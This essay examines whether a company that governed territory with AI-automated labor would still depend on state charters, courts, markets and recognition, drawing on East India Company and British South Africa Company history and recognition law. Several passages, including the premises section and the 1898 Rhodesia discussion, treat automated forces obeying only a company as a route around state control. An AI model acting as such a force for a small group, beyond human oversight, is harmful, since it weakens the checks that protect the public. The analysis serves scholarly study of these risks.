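# Charters, treaties and recognition: would companies that rule with AI still depend on states?

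## What did a company need in order to rule, apart from people to do the work?

In 1788 Edmund Burke, a philosopher and member of Parliament, called the English East India Company "a state in the disguise of a merchant". He was opening the impeachment of Warren Hastings, who had governed Bengal for the Company. Burke meant the phrase more or less literally, because the Company traded in spices, textiles and opium but also raised armies, minted coins, collected taxes and ran courts. By 1800 it ruled a fifth of the world with a larger military force than England's, according to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022).

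Historians use the term "company-state" for a trading company that also held powers of government, such as making war, taxing and judging. Philip Stern coined the term, and *Outsourcing Empire* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) uses it for profit-seeking firms whose founding charters gave them sovereign powers of war, peace and rule. A crown or parliament created a company by granting it a charter, which listed the company's powers and their limits. European rulers granted these powers because they wanted distant trade and conquest without paying for or managing them, and because a voyage between Europe and Asia took about five months each way.

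The English East India Company was founded in 1600, and in 1765 it began taxing ten million people in Bengal, about twice the population of England. The Dutch East India Company, or VOC, was founded in 1602 and came to govern parts of what is now Indonesia. Two British companies revived company rule in the late nineteenth century. The British North Borneo Company, under a royal charter of 1881, governed what is now the Malaysian state of Sabah. The British South Africa Company, founded by Cecil Rhodes and chartered in 1889, governed present-day Zimbabwe and Zambia. These later companies had less freedom because, according to a review of *Outsourcing Empire* in Connections, nineteenth-century states wanted companies to bear the costs of empire but were unwilling to share the powers of war and diplomacy with them.

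All of these companies needed soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, but they also needed permission from states. Burke argued to the House of Lords that the East India Company drew its authority both from British charters, without which it would not have been a public body, and from grants by the Mughal emperor, the nominal overlord of much of India. The most important grant was the diwani of 1765, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal.

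Four kinds of outside permission matter here: a charter from the home country, access to that country's courts and markets, recognition by foreign states, and a grant from a local ruler, such as a Mughal farman (an imperial decree that could confer trading rights). If these permissions bound a company only loosely compared with its need for labor, a company whose AI systems did the work might be able to ignore them.

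### Sovereignty, legitimacy and recognition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives the word's core meaning as supreme authority within a territory. Authority here means a right to command, not just the ability to make people obey. A sovereign's authority is supreme, unlike that of a police chief or a corporate executive, which is subordinate to someone else's.

By that standard the East India Company was not sovereign for most of its life, yet it made war and signed treaties. Historians explain this as layered sovereignty, an early modern arrangement in which several bodies held parts of sovereign power over the same place, often with no settled ranking among them. The French theorist Jean Bodin argued in 1576 that a ruler could not share sovereignty with subjects, but Srivastava treats this as a claim about how sovereignty should work, one that practice contradicted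 for another two centuries. A company that tried to rule territory today would face states that largely agree with Bodin.

Legitimacy, in the sociologist Max Weber's sense, is the belief among subjects or outsiders that a ruler has a right to rule. Many philosophers instead use the word to ask whether the ruler's power really is justified, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out both uses. The belief is what matters for how much a ruler can do without being resisted. Weber thought it produced steadier obedience than self-interest or habit did. If he was right, a legitimate ruler can spend less on soldiers, and a ruler whose soldiers were very cheap would have less reason to seek legitimacy.

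Recognition is a state's acceptance that another body is entitled to govern, make treaties or be treated as a sovereign. Crawford (2019), in *Recognition of states and governments*, distinguishes accepting that a state exists from accepting that a particular government may speak for it.

A ruler can have some of these three things without the others. Suppose a general seizes an island. The residents pay his taxes and obey his courts, and most of them think he has a right to rule because he ended a civil war, but no foreign government will deal with him. The general has effective control, which means he actually governs the territory, whether or not anyone recognizes his rule. He also has legitimacy at home. Because he is supreme on the island, he has the internal side of sovereignty. Without recognition, he lacks the external side, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to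 a no-trespassing law, a shared understanding that outsiders will not interfere. His neighbors may still stay away, but only because they choose to or fear his guns. If the residents stopped believing in his right to rule and obeyed only out of fear, he would still have effective control but would no longer have legitimacy.

### Does recognition make a state, or only acknowledge one?

Lawyers disagree about what the general lacks. Under the constitutive theory, recognition creates the state, so the island has no legal personality and no rights against other states until they accept it. Under the declaratory theory, the island is a state as soon as it meets the criteria for statehood, and recognition only acknowledges that.

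The *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933) is the usual text for the declaratory side. Article 1 lists four criteria: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Under Article 3 the political existence of a state does not depend on recognition by others. (The population criterion could be awkward for an automated company. A site full of machines and a few engineers has territory and perhaps a government, but hardly a permanent population.)

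The jurist Hersch Lauterpacht gave what Crawford considers the most careful defense of the constitutive theory. Lauterpacht reasoned that somebody has to decide whether a new community meets the criteria, and that without an impartial international body the existing states must do it. He added that they have a legal duty to recognize a community that qualifies. Crawford replies that such a duty presupposes an entity that already has the marks of statehood, so the theory reduces to its rival. He also raises practical objections, asking how many states must recognize the newcomer, whether it exists for some states and not for others, and whether a state that withholds recognition may annex it. Making admission to the United Nations the deciding act does not help much, since the two Koreas waited some 43 years for it and the UN Charter makes statehood a condition of membership.

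State practice is also evidence against the constitutive theory. Arab governments that refuse to recognize Israel have long held it to the obligations of a state under humanitarian law. Crawford concedes, however, that statehood is worth little if nobody will engage with the entity as a state. Other states can still choose whether to establish formal diplomatic relations or sign bilateral treaties with it. Finck writes that most legal scholars defend the declaratory theory, but that according to empirical research, recognition is central to how states are created.

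The choice of theory matters less than it might seem for a company that wants to rule territory. If the company met the criteria for statehood, the declaratory theory would give it a legal argument that outsiders must respect its existence. But neither theory would oblige anyone to trade with it, lend to it or receive its envoys.

### The argument in premises

The case for thinking that states would still hold an automated company in check runs as follows.

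1. Companies that ruled territory depended on the labor of many people, above all soldiers and clerks.
2. They also depended on outside permissions: charters, grants from local rulers, recognition by other states, and access to home courts and markets.
3. Advanced AI could take over the labor.
4. Taking over the labor does not by itself supply the permissions.
5. So a company that ruled with AI would still depend on states.

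The two claims about what companies depended on are historical and can be checked against records, but the claim that AI could take over the labor is a forecast. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, starts from the observation that even dictators today need other people to fight and administer for them. It considers AI systems that surpass top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that a government cannot antagonize its police and army too much, because they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do, and that automated forces would weaken this restraint. Both works are mainly about power within existing states, so applying them to a company that governs its own territory requires a further inference.

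Most of the difficulty is in the fourth premise, although it looks like a truism. A machine that does a soldier's job does not thereby produce a charter. But if the charter bound the company mainly because the company needed something else that the state controlled, such as money to pay soldiers, automation might loosen the charter's hold without replacing the charter. Some evidence supports this worry. On Phillips and Sharman's account, as Connections summarizes it, the East India Company's turn to large armies and territorial conquest after 1750 made it more dependent on Parliament for funds, which came with oversight. If the armies had cost a tenth as much, Parliament might have had less control over the company.

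The second premise also has a weak point, because "depended" is ambiguous. A company may seek a permission because it cannot survive without it, or because the permission is useful and easy to get. Only the first kind of dependence supports the conclusion.

Writers who compare technology companies with the East India Company mostly focus on something other than the Company's dependence on the state. Some write about political influence. An opinion piece in ThePrint compares the election spending of AI companies (firms that develop or run advanced AI systems) with the Company's hold on the House of Commons in the 1770s, when, it says, nearly a quarter of members held its stock or drew its pay. The figure is uncertain, since Common Dreams quotes a historian who puts the share of members holding stock at about 40 percent. *The Invisible Charter*, a paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference,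 likens AI laboratories to the Company because countries come to rely on models they cannot inspect or replace, which makes states dependent on companies rather than the reverse.

*Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this question. It compares technology founders who have territorial ambitions with the company-states that European and Asian powers treated as sovereign. The old companies kept their own armies, whereas the founders rely on existing states to turn property into territory. Even the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who proposes "network states" as communities that would replace the territorial state, includes diplomatic recognition in his definition. *Digital Sovereigns* (2025) adds that technology companies control no territory and depend on states for basic operational and legal support. The five-step argument combines this work with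 the history of company-states, the law of recognition and forecasts about automated labor.

### If recognition follows power

The rival view is that the need for charters, treaties and recognition never constrained companies much. If a body actually governs a place, on this view, others will eventually treat it as the government, and formal recognition will follow. Thomas Hobbes held a blunt version of this idea, since he drew no distinction between effective and legitimate authority.

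The East India Company's history gives this view a good deal of support. When the Company sued Thomas Sandys, an unlicensed trader, in the 1680s, the court observed that "possession will in time give a right", although it also traced the Company's powers to the Crown. The Company received the diwani after it had won Bengal by force at Plassey in 1757. Robert Clive, who led the Company's forces there, wrote in 1765 that "We must indeed become the Nabobs ourselves in Fact, if not in Name". The nabobs, or nawabs, were the Mughal governors of Bengal.

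In international law, a government can exist without recognition from other states, as the *Tinoco* arbitration shows. Tinoco's revolutionary government ruled Costa Rica for thirty months without recognition from Britain, among others, and Britain later brought claims based on concessions that government had granted. The arbitrator, William Howard Taft, held that non-recognition could not outweigh the evidence that Tinoco had in fact governed. According to Crawford, the legal standard for a government is secure control of all or most of the state's territory.

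In *Tinoco*, Costa Rica was already a state, and the dispute was over who had acted for it. A company with new territory would have to show that a state existed there at all, so the case is weaker support for the company than it first appears.

The Company's later history does not fully fit the rival view either. Srivastava studied the records of 16,740 meetings of its managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795 and found that, after the conquest of Bengal, they increasingly described the Company's sovereignty as its own right rather than a privilege on loan from Crown and Parliament. The English state rejected this claim and asserted its own supremacy, and Parliament tightened its oversight in Acts of 1773 and 1784. A defender of the rival view can answer that power still decided the matter, because Britain was stronger than the Company. The answer depends on what happened to particular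 companies when someone took a particular permission away, not on general arguments.

So the same three questions apply to each dependence, including labor: what did the other party withdraw, how soon did the company have to yield, and could it find a substitute? Concessions that a company made under threat also count as evidence. The record may show the fewest open breaks where a company was most dependent, because the company gave in before the other party acted.

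Speed matters because a company has time to arrange its affairs if losing a permission takes years to have an effect. An order from London took about five months to reach Calcutta by sea, while a garrison's refusal to fight would be felt the same day. A company could also use one permission as a substitute for another. The East India Company's directors told their subordinates to obtain Mughal grants in the name of the Company only, and not of the English nation, so that the emperor's decree would help them keep the English government out of their affairs in Asia.

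## How far did charters and Parliament control the companies?

The British state firmly controlled its companies when their privileges came up for renewal or when they needed rescuing from debt. Between these occasions it had much less control. Ministers often learned of a war or an annexation after it had begun, and the East India Company had friends and stockholders in the Parliament that was supposed to restrain it.

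### What the charters granted and reserved

The charter of 1600 gave the East India Company a monopoly on English trade with Asia and the right to license others to take part. The Company could make laws and punish offenders, as long as the laws were not "repugnant to the Laws of England". According to *Founding of the English East India Company and early settlements*, the grant ran for fifteen years, and the Crown could end it on two years' notice if it appeared harmful to the state. The charter lacked the explicit powers of war and diplomacy that the Dutch gave the VOC, according to a commentary published with the *Charter of the East India Company*. Srivastava finds that the Company could wage war from 1600, but only with the Crown's ships.

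The Company gained most of its military powers under Charles II. From 1661 it could send out its own warships, men and ammunition, choose its own commanders, and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers. In 1669 the king gave it Bombay, which he had received from Portugal in his wife's dowry. The grant included the "absolute Dominion, and Sovereignty" of the port and island, the first use of the word sovereignty in the Company's charters. From 1677 the Company could also mint its own money.

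The Crown and Parliament kept some legal control over how the Company used these powers. A charter of 1726 set up or remodeled courts in Madras, Bombay and Calcutta. The losing party could appeal to the king in council in the more important civil cases. An Act of 1754 let English courts punish the Company's governors and councils for oppression. Appeals and prosecutions were both remedies after the event, and someone had to bring the case to England.

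Srivastava, following Stern, writes that neither Crown nor Parliament could simply revoke these grants. This seems to conflict with the notice clause of 1600, and with three charters of 1693 and 1694 that the state could end on three years' notice. The claims could both be true if the state could lawfully end the Company's charter but would then have needed someone else to carry on the trade.

### Why renewal gave Parliament leverage

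The monopoly was the main right that expired. Without it, the Company would still have had to pay for forts and garrisons, while rivals without those costs could have sold the same goods for less. Whoever could renew the monopoly could therefore demand something in return.

In the 1690s Parliament took over that power from the Crown. According to *The Government of India*, a digest of the statutes with a long historical introduction, the House of Commons, pressed by rival merchants, proposed in 1691 to enlarge the Company's capital and limit how much stock one person could hold. Sir Josiah Child, who dominated the Company, refused the terms, and the Commons asked the king to give the Company notice. The Company then forfeited its charter by neglecting to pay a new tax on joint-stock companies. Child got the charter back in October 1693, through lavish bribery according to the digest, but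 he had to accept much of what he had refused in 1691.

Almost at once, the directors had the ship *Redbridge* detained in the Thames because they believed it was bound for Asia. The Commons responded in January 1694 by resolving that all English subjects had an equal right to trade to the East Indies unless an Act of Parliament prohibited it. The Company told its agents in Asia to ignore the resolution and show unlicensed traders no mercy, so in practice the trade stayed closed.

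The Company could ignore a resolution more easily than a rival backed by an Act of Parliament. In 1698 Charles Montagu, the chancellor of the exchequer, wanted to borrow £2 million. The Company offered £700,000 in return for a monopoly secured by law. Montagu turned to its rivals instead, and Parliament authorized a new company with exclusive rights to the trade and let the old one trade only until September 1701.

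That was about as complete a withdrawal of permission as the Company met before the nineteenth century, but the Company got around it. It subscribed £315,000 to its rival's capital, which gave it a share in the new privileges, and obtained a private Act that let it continue as a trading corporation until the state repaid the whole £2 million. It also already had the capital and plant that the India trade required, which its rival lacked. The two companies agreed to combine in 1702 and had become a single United Company by 1709.

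Parliament then sold extensions of the monopoly. In 1707 the Company lent the state a further £1.2 million without interest in return for a monopoly until 1726. The state had been paying 8 percent on £2 million, or £160,000 a year. It now paid the same sum on £3.2 million, so the rate fell to 5 percent. In 1730 the Company lent £200,000 free of interest and accepted 4 percent on the older debt, which saved the state £32,000 a year. In 1744 it lent more than £1 million at 3 percent and kept its monopoly until 1780.

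Parliament asked for these substantial sums but made few demands for better conduct in Asia. The digest covers the half-century after the merger only briefly because so little of constitutional importance happened then. The Company lost more at later renewals. The *East India Company Act 1793* continued the monopoly for twenty years and required three years' notice before Parliament could end it. Keith's *Speeches & Documents on Indian Policy* (1922) describes how Parliament in 1813 renewed the Company's powers of government for another twenty years but took away its trading monopoly, except on tea. In 1833 the Company stopped trading and became purely an administrator of territory.

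Even in 1813, Parliament rejected Lord Grenville's proposal that the Crown govern India directly. In Keith's account, it did not want to settle who would then hand out the Indian appointments.

The state had leverage over the Company because the Company wanted a protected market. Cheaper soldiers and clerks would have reduced its costs but would not have kept other English merchants out of the trade.

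### From a privilege to a right

Srivastava's finding that the Company came to claim sovereignty as its own right is based on the minutes of its directors, who met three times a week, and its shareholders, who met every quarter. She read the minutes without a fixed list of terms because the words "sovereign" and "sovereignty" were not yet well established, and searching for them would have missed most of the relevant discussions. She found that directors usually claimed sovereignty by talking about "rights", and she counted a discussion whenever the Company's sovereignty in this sense was on the agenda.

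Her chart of these discussions covers the directors' meetings from 1750 to 1775. It peaks around the peace agreements with the French in 1753 and 1765 and with the VOC in 1761. The subject came up more often after the diwani of 1765, and most often in 1773, when Parliament was passing an Act to regulate the Company.

The wording of the Company's claims also changed. When the directors petitioned Parliament in 1698 against the rival company, they defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances". In the disputes of 1772 and 1773, the directors spoke only of rights. Robert Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company was sovereign over a country larger than France and Spain together, and he did not mention that anyone had delegated this sovereignty to it.

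A count of this kind shows when a subject came up, but it is weak evidence of what the directors believed. A petition to Parliament is advocacy, and any firm would talk about its rights more in a year when Parliament threatened them. The chart also starts in 1750, so it cannot show a change from the 1680s, and the long-run claim rests on her reading of particular documents.

Some of those documents suggest that the change was smaller than it looks. In the mid-1680s the directors already held that Crown and Parliament were sovereign only in England, Wales and the town of Berwick. In 1689 they told their council in Bombay that revenue must "make us a nation in India". In the 1770s, as Srivastava acknowledges, they still based their claim on the charter, although they now treated it as legally protected property rather than a favor. The Company may simply have claimed as much independence as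 it could at every stage, and there was far more to claim once it held Bengal.

### The contest over Bengal

In 1767 the argument over rights turned to money. The directors accepted that the public had some claim on the Company's trading profits but denied it any claim on the revenue of Bengal. Lord Chatham replied that the Crown held the legal right to the territory. His position was awkward because the Mughal emperor, not the king of England, had granted the diwani, the right to collect that revenue.

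Parliament held an inquiry, and the Company settled by agreeing to pay the state £400,000 a year, leaving undecided who owned Bengal. Srivastava sees the payment as a substitute for a claim on the revenue. Keith calls it the price of permission to stay in possession and adds that Parliament, by taking the money, tacitly connived at the misgovernment of the province. The payment was small relative to the Company's receipts, which Clive put at between five and six million pounds a year. If he was right, the state had settled for 7 or 8 percent of them.

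Two years later the Crown asked the Company to give the commander of a royal ship going to India a vote in the Company's councils there. The directors refused him a general vote on war and peace, but let him take part in those deliberations when the king's forces were involved.

This arrangement lasted only while the Company could pay. Wars, corruption and the loss of its American tea trade to Dutch smugglers brought on a financial crisis within three years. By Keith's figures, the famine of 1770 killed or drove off a third of Bengal's population, and the directors had to ask the government to waive the annual payment.

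Lord North, the prime minister, used the crisis to demand oversight. In exchange for a rescue loan, which Srivastava puts at £1.5 million and other accounts put slightly lower, he proposed a governor-general for India and a say for the state in choosing officials. The Company had borrowed from the government before without accepting oversight. A House of Commons Committee of Secrecy inspected the Company's books. Its report covered, among other things, how far each of the Company's governments in India had followed or exceeded the directors' orders, and therefore whether the directors in London controlled the government in Calcutta.

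The East India Company's directors fought hardest over appointments. A letter to India and its reply took ten months, so officials there had to make the decisions, and choosing those officials was the closest thing to controlling them. When Parliament resolved in 1773 that the Company's territory, army and treaties belonged by right to the state, the Company replied that it would rather go without the government loan than accept the terms.

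The Company did not have to choose, because it used its connections in Parliament and North gave way on the largest points. He dropped the question of who owned Bengal and left the monopoly alone, because it was the main way to bring Indian revenue to Britain. Members of Parliament voted by a wide margin that all territory conquered by British subjects belonged to the Crown, but the Company went on governing the territory. Parliament also cleared Clive, whose fortune it had been investigating.

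The Company did accept new institutions, which it was unlikely to have done without the debt. The Act of 1773 made Warren Hastings governor-general, gave him some authority over Madras and Bombay, and set up a council to control him. The council thwarted him for its first two years, until a member died in 1776 and he could prevail with his casting vote. Parliament also set up a Supreme Court in Calcutta without defining where its authority ended and the governor-general's began, and *Hastings's Administration* describes the conflict that followed. According to Banglapedia's *Pitt's India Act, 1784*, corruption stayed as rampant as before.

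### The ban on conquest and the trial of Hastings

Hastings proved hard to remove. In June 1782 Parliament called on the directors to dismiss him for unlawfully imprisoning the raja of Benares. They agreed in August but changed their minds in October. Hastings had been gaining ground in a war against the Marathas, the strongest Indian power of the time, and the directors argued that it would be wrong to weaken his authority at such a critical moment. The war, which Parliament had not authorized, thus helped keep him in office.

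Pitt's India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control of six commissioners to supervise the East India Company's directors. The Company kept the right to appoint its officials in India, but the Board could recall any of them. The Act also declared schemes of conquest contrary to the wish, honor and policy of the nation. Keith notes, however, that officials could still start an aggressive war with the consent of the directors or their Secret Committee. The Act therefore required officials in India to get approval from London before a war of conquest, but did not ban such wars outright.

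Officials could also avoid following instructions by reinterpreting them. Shortly before the Act became law, Hastings wanted to intervene in a conflict in Delhi, although the directors had told him to stay out of disputes between "Country Powers", meaning Indian states. He argued that the Mughal emperor did not count as one because his authority was fleeting.

The wars went on after 1784. Lord Cornwallis defeated Tipu, the ruler of Mysore, and took territory from him in 1792. His successor, Sir John Shore, kept to the policy, and in 1795 he let the Nizam of Hyderabad, whom Cornwallis had made an ally, lose to the Marathas. Lord Wellesley abandoned the policy after 1798. His forces killed Tipu in 1799, and he later annexed the Carnatic in southern India, forced the ruler of Oudh to give up territory, and fought the Marathas. By the time an attack on Bharatpur failed in 1805, the directors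 had already tired of his policy and secured his recall. Keith, writing in 1922, still described the land taken from Oudh as part of a British province.

Keith, whose explanation suited his admiration for the empire, wrote that Parliament disavowed dominion "but facts proved too strong to be resisted". It is at least as likely that Parliament did not try very hard to prevent conquest. In 1812, after all of Wellesley's annexations and with the Company's privileges about to expire, a Commons committee concluded that Company rule had on the whole benefited the people of India. Parliament then had a good opportunity to punish conquest, but it renewed the Company's powers of government. The wars show that the ban went unenforced, but they are poor evidence that Britain could not have enforced it.

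Parliament could also punish individuals. Its most serious attempt was the impeachment of Hastings, in which the House of Commons prosecuted and the House of Lords judged. The trial opened on 13 February 1788, three years after Hastings had left India. Burke read out Hastings's claim that the Company's sovereignty over Benares rested on Mughal law and custom, not on any Act of Parliament. Burke answered that Parliament had never granted absolute power and that no legitimate government could. He called the Company "a subordinate sovereign power", meaning that it governed people with sovereign power but remained under the state that had entrusted it with the task.

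The Lords acquitted Hastings on 23 April 1795. Burke had expected this because the Company had friends in Parliament and corruption was widespread. Keith considers the verdict just but the delay intolerable, and thinks the trial proved impeachment "too rusty for modern use". Whether or not the verdict was just, the trial was a weak deterrent. The verdict came ten years after Hastings gave up his post, and Wellesley began his conquests within four years of it. The directors do not seem to have felt threatened. They had thanked Hastings unanimously on his return, sent Parliament no petition about the impeachment, and hired no lawyers until the trial was about to begin. Srivastava argues that the trial still mattered because it made the Company's abuses public and prepared opinion for closer regulation in the next century.

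### The British South Africa Company

By 1889 the government was writing its control into the charter from the start. The British South Africa Company's charter, published in The London Gazette, required it to obey the Secretary of State, the responsible minister in London, if he objected to its dealings with a foreign power or its treatment of the inhabitants. He could also decide any dispute between the Company and a chief. The Company needed his approval for its laws, and it had to send him accounts, a report and a budget estimate every year.

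The closing articles of the charter, as printed in The London Gazette, let the Crown rewrite its administrative parts after twenty-five years and every ten years after that. They also let the Crown revoke the whole charter at any time if the Company substantially failed to observe its terms. The East India Company had faced nothing so strict in its first century and a half.

Parliament, though, had no part in granting the charter. Sir John Swinburne, a member with property claims in the region, moved in August 1889 to delay it. He complained that private adventurers would get as much power as the old East India Company and would drag Britain into an expensive war. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the government replied that ministers had always granted charters without submitting them to Parliament, and that they had reserved "the fullest power of control" for themselves.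 Another member vouched for the directors as substantial men, two of whom were well known from former Parliaments. Most of the House had already left London for the summer, and Swinburne lost by 70 votes to 20.

In the last days of 1895 Leander Starr Jameson, the Company's administrator, led a force drawn largely from its police into the Transvaal, a neighboring Boer republic. He hoped to support a rising in Johannesburg, but the rising failed and the Boers captured him within days. The charter had allowed the Company a police force to keep peace and order in its own territory. Most of the minister's powers under the charter were powers to object, which were of little use against an invasion that lasted less than a week.

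The Raid gave the government an obvious opportunity to revoke the charter, but the government left it in force. It waited until October 1898 to issue the *Southern Rhodesia Order in Council*, which left the Company in charge of general administration. The Company still chose the Administrator, subject to the minister's approval, and paid the officials. It also named five of the nine ordinary members of a new Legislative Council, and settlers elected the other four. But a British Resident Commissioner now sat in the Company's councils, where he could speak but not vote, and he could demand any document. No law took effect until the High Commissioner, Britain's senior representative in South Africa, had approved it.

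The Company lost almost all of its armed force. The *Southern Rhodesia Order in Council, 1898*, printed in The London Gazette, put the military police under the "direct control and authority" of the High Commissioner. It defined them as all military, volunteer and police forces in the territory, except any civil police he chose to exempt. The minister appointed their commander, whose salary Parliament paid. The commander could not begin anything like a military operation without permission from one of the two British commissioners.

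In the 1889 debate, the government had said that it wanted to spread British influence in Africa without taking on the responsibilities of a larger protectorate. Revoking the British South Africa Company's charter would have brought those responsibilities, including the salaries that the Company was paying. The state needed the Company's money and staff, which probably made the threat of revocation less credible than the charter's wording suggests. Company rule lasted until 1923 and ended, according to South African History Online, because the white settlers had tired of it. The Company itself continued, and its 1936 exhibition catalogue, *The Story of Rhodesia Told in a Series of Historical Pictures*, still lists a London head office and a full board of directors.

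Britain's remedy in 1898 was to leave the charter in place and put the Company's armed men under a different commander. It could do this because soldiers and policemen can take orders from a new superior. A company could build an automated force that obeyed only the company. A government would then need the company's cooperation, or control of the machines, to put that force under a new commander.

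## What did companies need from the courts and markets of their home state?

The chartered companies fought and taxed abroad, but their ships sailed from British ports, their goods went to London warehouses, and most of their shareholders lived in Britain. They needed British courts to stop rivals and turn away foreign claimants, and British buyers and investors for money. The courts usually helped, but on the basis that the companies' powers belonged to the Crown. Money was harder to replace, and the East India Company nearly went bankrupt in London even while it was collecting Bengal's taxes.

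### Stopping a rival on the Thames

An interloper was a merchant who traded inside a company's monopoly without its license. The East India Company could pursue interlopers in the Indian Ocean, but it could catch them more easily in London, where they loaded their ships and sold their cargoes.

In 1682 the Company had the Admiralty stop Thomas Sandys's ship on the Thames and then brought him before the Court of Chancery, according to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*. Sandys did not deny that he planned to sail east. He argued that the Admiralty had jurisdiction only over the high seas, and that the common law gave him the right to make the voyage because a charter for a monopoly was void.

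The dispute ended up in the King's Bench, a common-law court, where the Company sued Sandys for damages. *The Argument of a Learned Counsel, upon an Action of the Case*, a lawyer's speech printed in 1696, opens with the April 1661 charter that the Company relied on. The Bodleian Library's *Pleadings and Judgment in the case of the East India Company* dates the proceedings from summer 1683 to early 1685.

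The Company argued that it had earned its monopoly because it, not the Crown, maintained the forts, soldiers and diplomacy that made trade with Asia possible. Sandys's side replied that if the Company did all that, the charter had altered the constitution of England and created "a sort of republic for the management of trade".

Lord Chief Justice Jeffreys found for the Company. According to the title of *The Argument of the Lord Chief Justice*, printed in 1689, he "adjudged good" its exclusive patent. He based his decision on the king's powers, not on the Company's services. He reasoned that the king alone controlled this trade, as he controlled war and peace, and by declaring war could end even a trade settled by an Act of Parliament. In a passage reproduced in *The East India Company v Sandys*, Jeffreys added that the king could at any time forbid foreign merchants to enter his dominions.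 A king with these powers could allow one company to trade and exclude everyone else.

The Company won, but on grounds that made its monopoly depend on the king's grant. That became a weakness when James II lost his throne in 1688. Historians commonly hold that the King's Bench soon reversed the Sandys decision in *Nightingale v. Bridges*, a case about the Royal African Company's monopoly, and so ended the Crown's power to enforce such grants by royal authority alone. *Parting Companies* disputes the broader claim that the courts consistently sided with Parliament against the monopolies. On either account, a royal grant no longer gave reliable protection, which helps explain why the Company tried to buy a statutory monopoly in 1698.

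### Lawsuits from Indian rulers

The courts were also a danger to the Company. An Indian ruler who could not recover his money from the Company in Madras could sue in London, where it kept much of its property. The doctrine of act of state removed most of this danger. Under it, ordinary courts decline to judge what a sovereign does toward outsiders.

The leading early case came from the Carnatic, a region in southeastern India. Its ruler, Muhammad Ali Khan Wallajah, borrowed heavily from the Company and its officials, largely to pay for wars (Davis 2022, *Empire in Equity*). In 1781, during a war with Mysore, he assigned the revenues of his territory to the Company for as long as the war lasted. The war ended in 1784, but the Company kept the assignment. Two later agreements, in 1785 and 1787, did not settle the matter.

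The Nawab's lawyers asked Chancery for an account of what the Company had collected against what he owed. They claimed that the Company had collected more than the debt and should pay back the difference. They argued that this was an ordinary case of debtor and creditor. They cited *Penn v. Lord Baltimore* (1750), in which Chancery had enforced a boundary agreement between the proprietors of Pennsylvania and Maryland even though the dispute also touched on who governed the land.

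The Company replied that it and the Nawab were both sovereign powers, that their agreement concerned peace and war, and that "a suit between sovereigns is perfectly new". This was a bold argument because the Company had relied on a grant from the king to win its case against Sandys.

In 1791 Lord Chancellor Thurlow rejected the East India Company's plea because its lawyers had not set out facts showing that it had acted as a sovereign. The Company then filed an answer that relied on the agreements of 1785 and 1787. Thurlow later lost his office, and the commissioners who sat in his place dismissed the suit in January 1793, holding that the agreement was "not mercantile in its nature, but political".

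According to a summary of the ruling in *Nabob of The Carnatic v East India Company*, the Company won because it had acted as an independent state "under powers granted by charter and act of parliament". The Nawab's own lawyers had conceded that the Company was the state's delegate, and not liable, when it made war or peace. The Company's lawyers said his complaint belonged with the Board of Control. The sovereignty argument therefore moved the dispute from one British institution to another and left the Company within Britain's reach.

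Davis also describes an earlier dispute that turned out differently. In 1763 Robert Clive claimed an annual payment that the nawab of Bengal had granted him and that the Company refused to honor. Thurlow, then a rising lawyer, advised the Company that Chancery could not decide a claim founded on the use of force abroad. Clive obtained the opposite advice from two former attorneys general, among others. The Company feared defeat and scandal, so it let him have the money for ten years. Clive was famous and had powerful friends in London. The Nawab of the Carnatic had spent heavily on members of Parliament, but the House of Commons took no action on his petition. He died in 1795, before the House of Lords could decide his appeal, and the Company took over the whole Carnatic in 1801.

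The courts extended the doctrine further in *Secretary of State v. Kamachee Boye Sahaba* (1859). The Company had seized the state and property of the Raja of Tanjore after his death, and his widow sued. By the time the case reached the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the empire, the Crown had taken over the government of India and was defending the seizure. Lord Kingsdown found it "extremely difficult" to discover any legal right behind the seizure, according to a member of Parliament who quoted his judgment in March 1861, as recorded in Hansard. The Attorney General had called the seizure violent and unjustifiable. *Secretary of State in Council of India v Kamachee Boye Sahab* quotes Kingsdown's reason for still ruling against the widow, which was that ordinary courts could neither decide what was right between independent states nor enforce a decision.

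Perreau-Saussine (2008), in *British Acts of State in English Courts*, separates three justifications for the doctrine. Judges may treat acts of state as political and outside the law altogether, as Kingsdown did. They may say that international law governs the acts but that English courts are the wrong place to apply it. Or they may accept "act of state" as a defense only if the act was just and the government offered fair compensation. The Company would have had much less protection under the third, because it would have had to pay for what it took.

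Even in Kingsdown's version, the protection had limits. People could sue the Company over its ordinary business, and when the Crown took over in 1858, Parliament let them bring the same claims against the Secretary of State, as a judgment on Indian Kanoon explains. The protection also depended on the other party's status, and a ruler could be worse off in court for having been more independent. In *Forester v Secretary of State for India in Council*, available on Court Kutchehry, the Privy Council distinguished the Tanjore case because the Raja had kept at least "the shadow" of independent sovereignty, while the Begum Sumroo, whose lands were in dispute, had not.

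Annexation could also leave a ruler's creditors with nothing. In *Doss v. Secretary of State for India in Council* (1875), claimants sought payment from the King of Oudh's former revenues for a debt he had taken on in 1794. The court reasoned that nobody could have forced the king to pay, so nobody could force the Company to pay after it annexed his kingdom in 1856.

In 1905 the judges in *Hemchand Devchand vs Azam Sakarlal Chhotamlal* reviewed these cases and described the Company's power as "a delegated sovereignty", limited by its charters and by statute. A trading firm that seized a dead king's treasury without that delegation could not have used the same defense. It would have had to persuade the court that it was itself a state, or answer for the seizure like anyone else.

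### Who owned the land of Southern Rhodesia?

In 1918 the British South Africa Company learned what its delegated power meant for the ownership of land in Southern Rhodesia that it had not yet granted to anyone. *An Empire Lawsuit*, a newspaper report from that year, put this land at about 50 million acres, which is roughly half the country.

The dispute began in 1902, when members of the colony's Legislative Council argued that if the Company owned the land, it should pay tax on it. In 1914 the Council resolved that the Company had never owned the land as private property, and the government referred the question to the Privy Council. Its judgment, *In re Southern Rhodesia* (1919), describes four claimants: the Company, the elected members of the Legislative Council, the Crown, and the African inhabitants, whose lawyers were paid by sympathizers in Britain.

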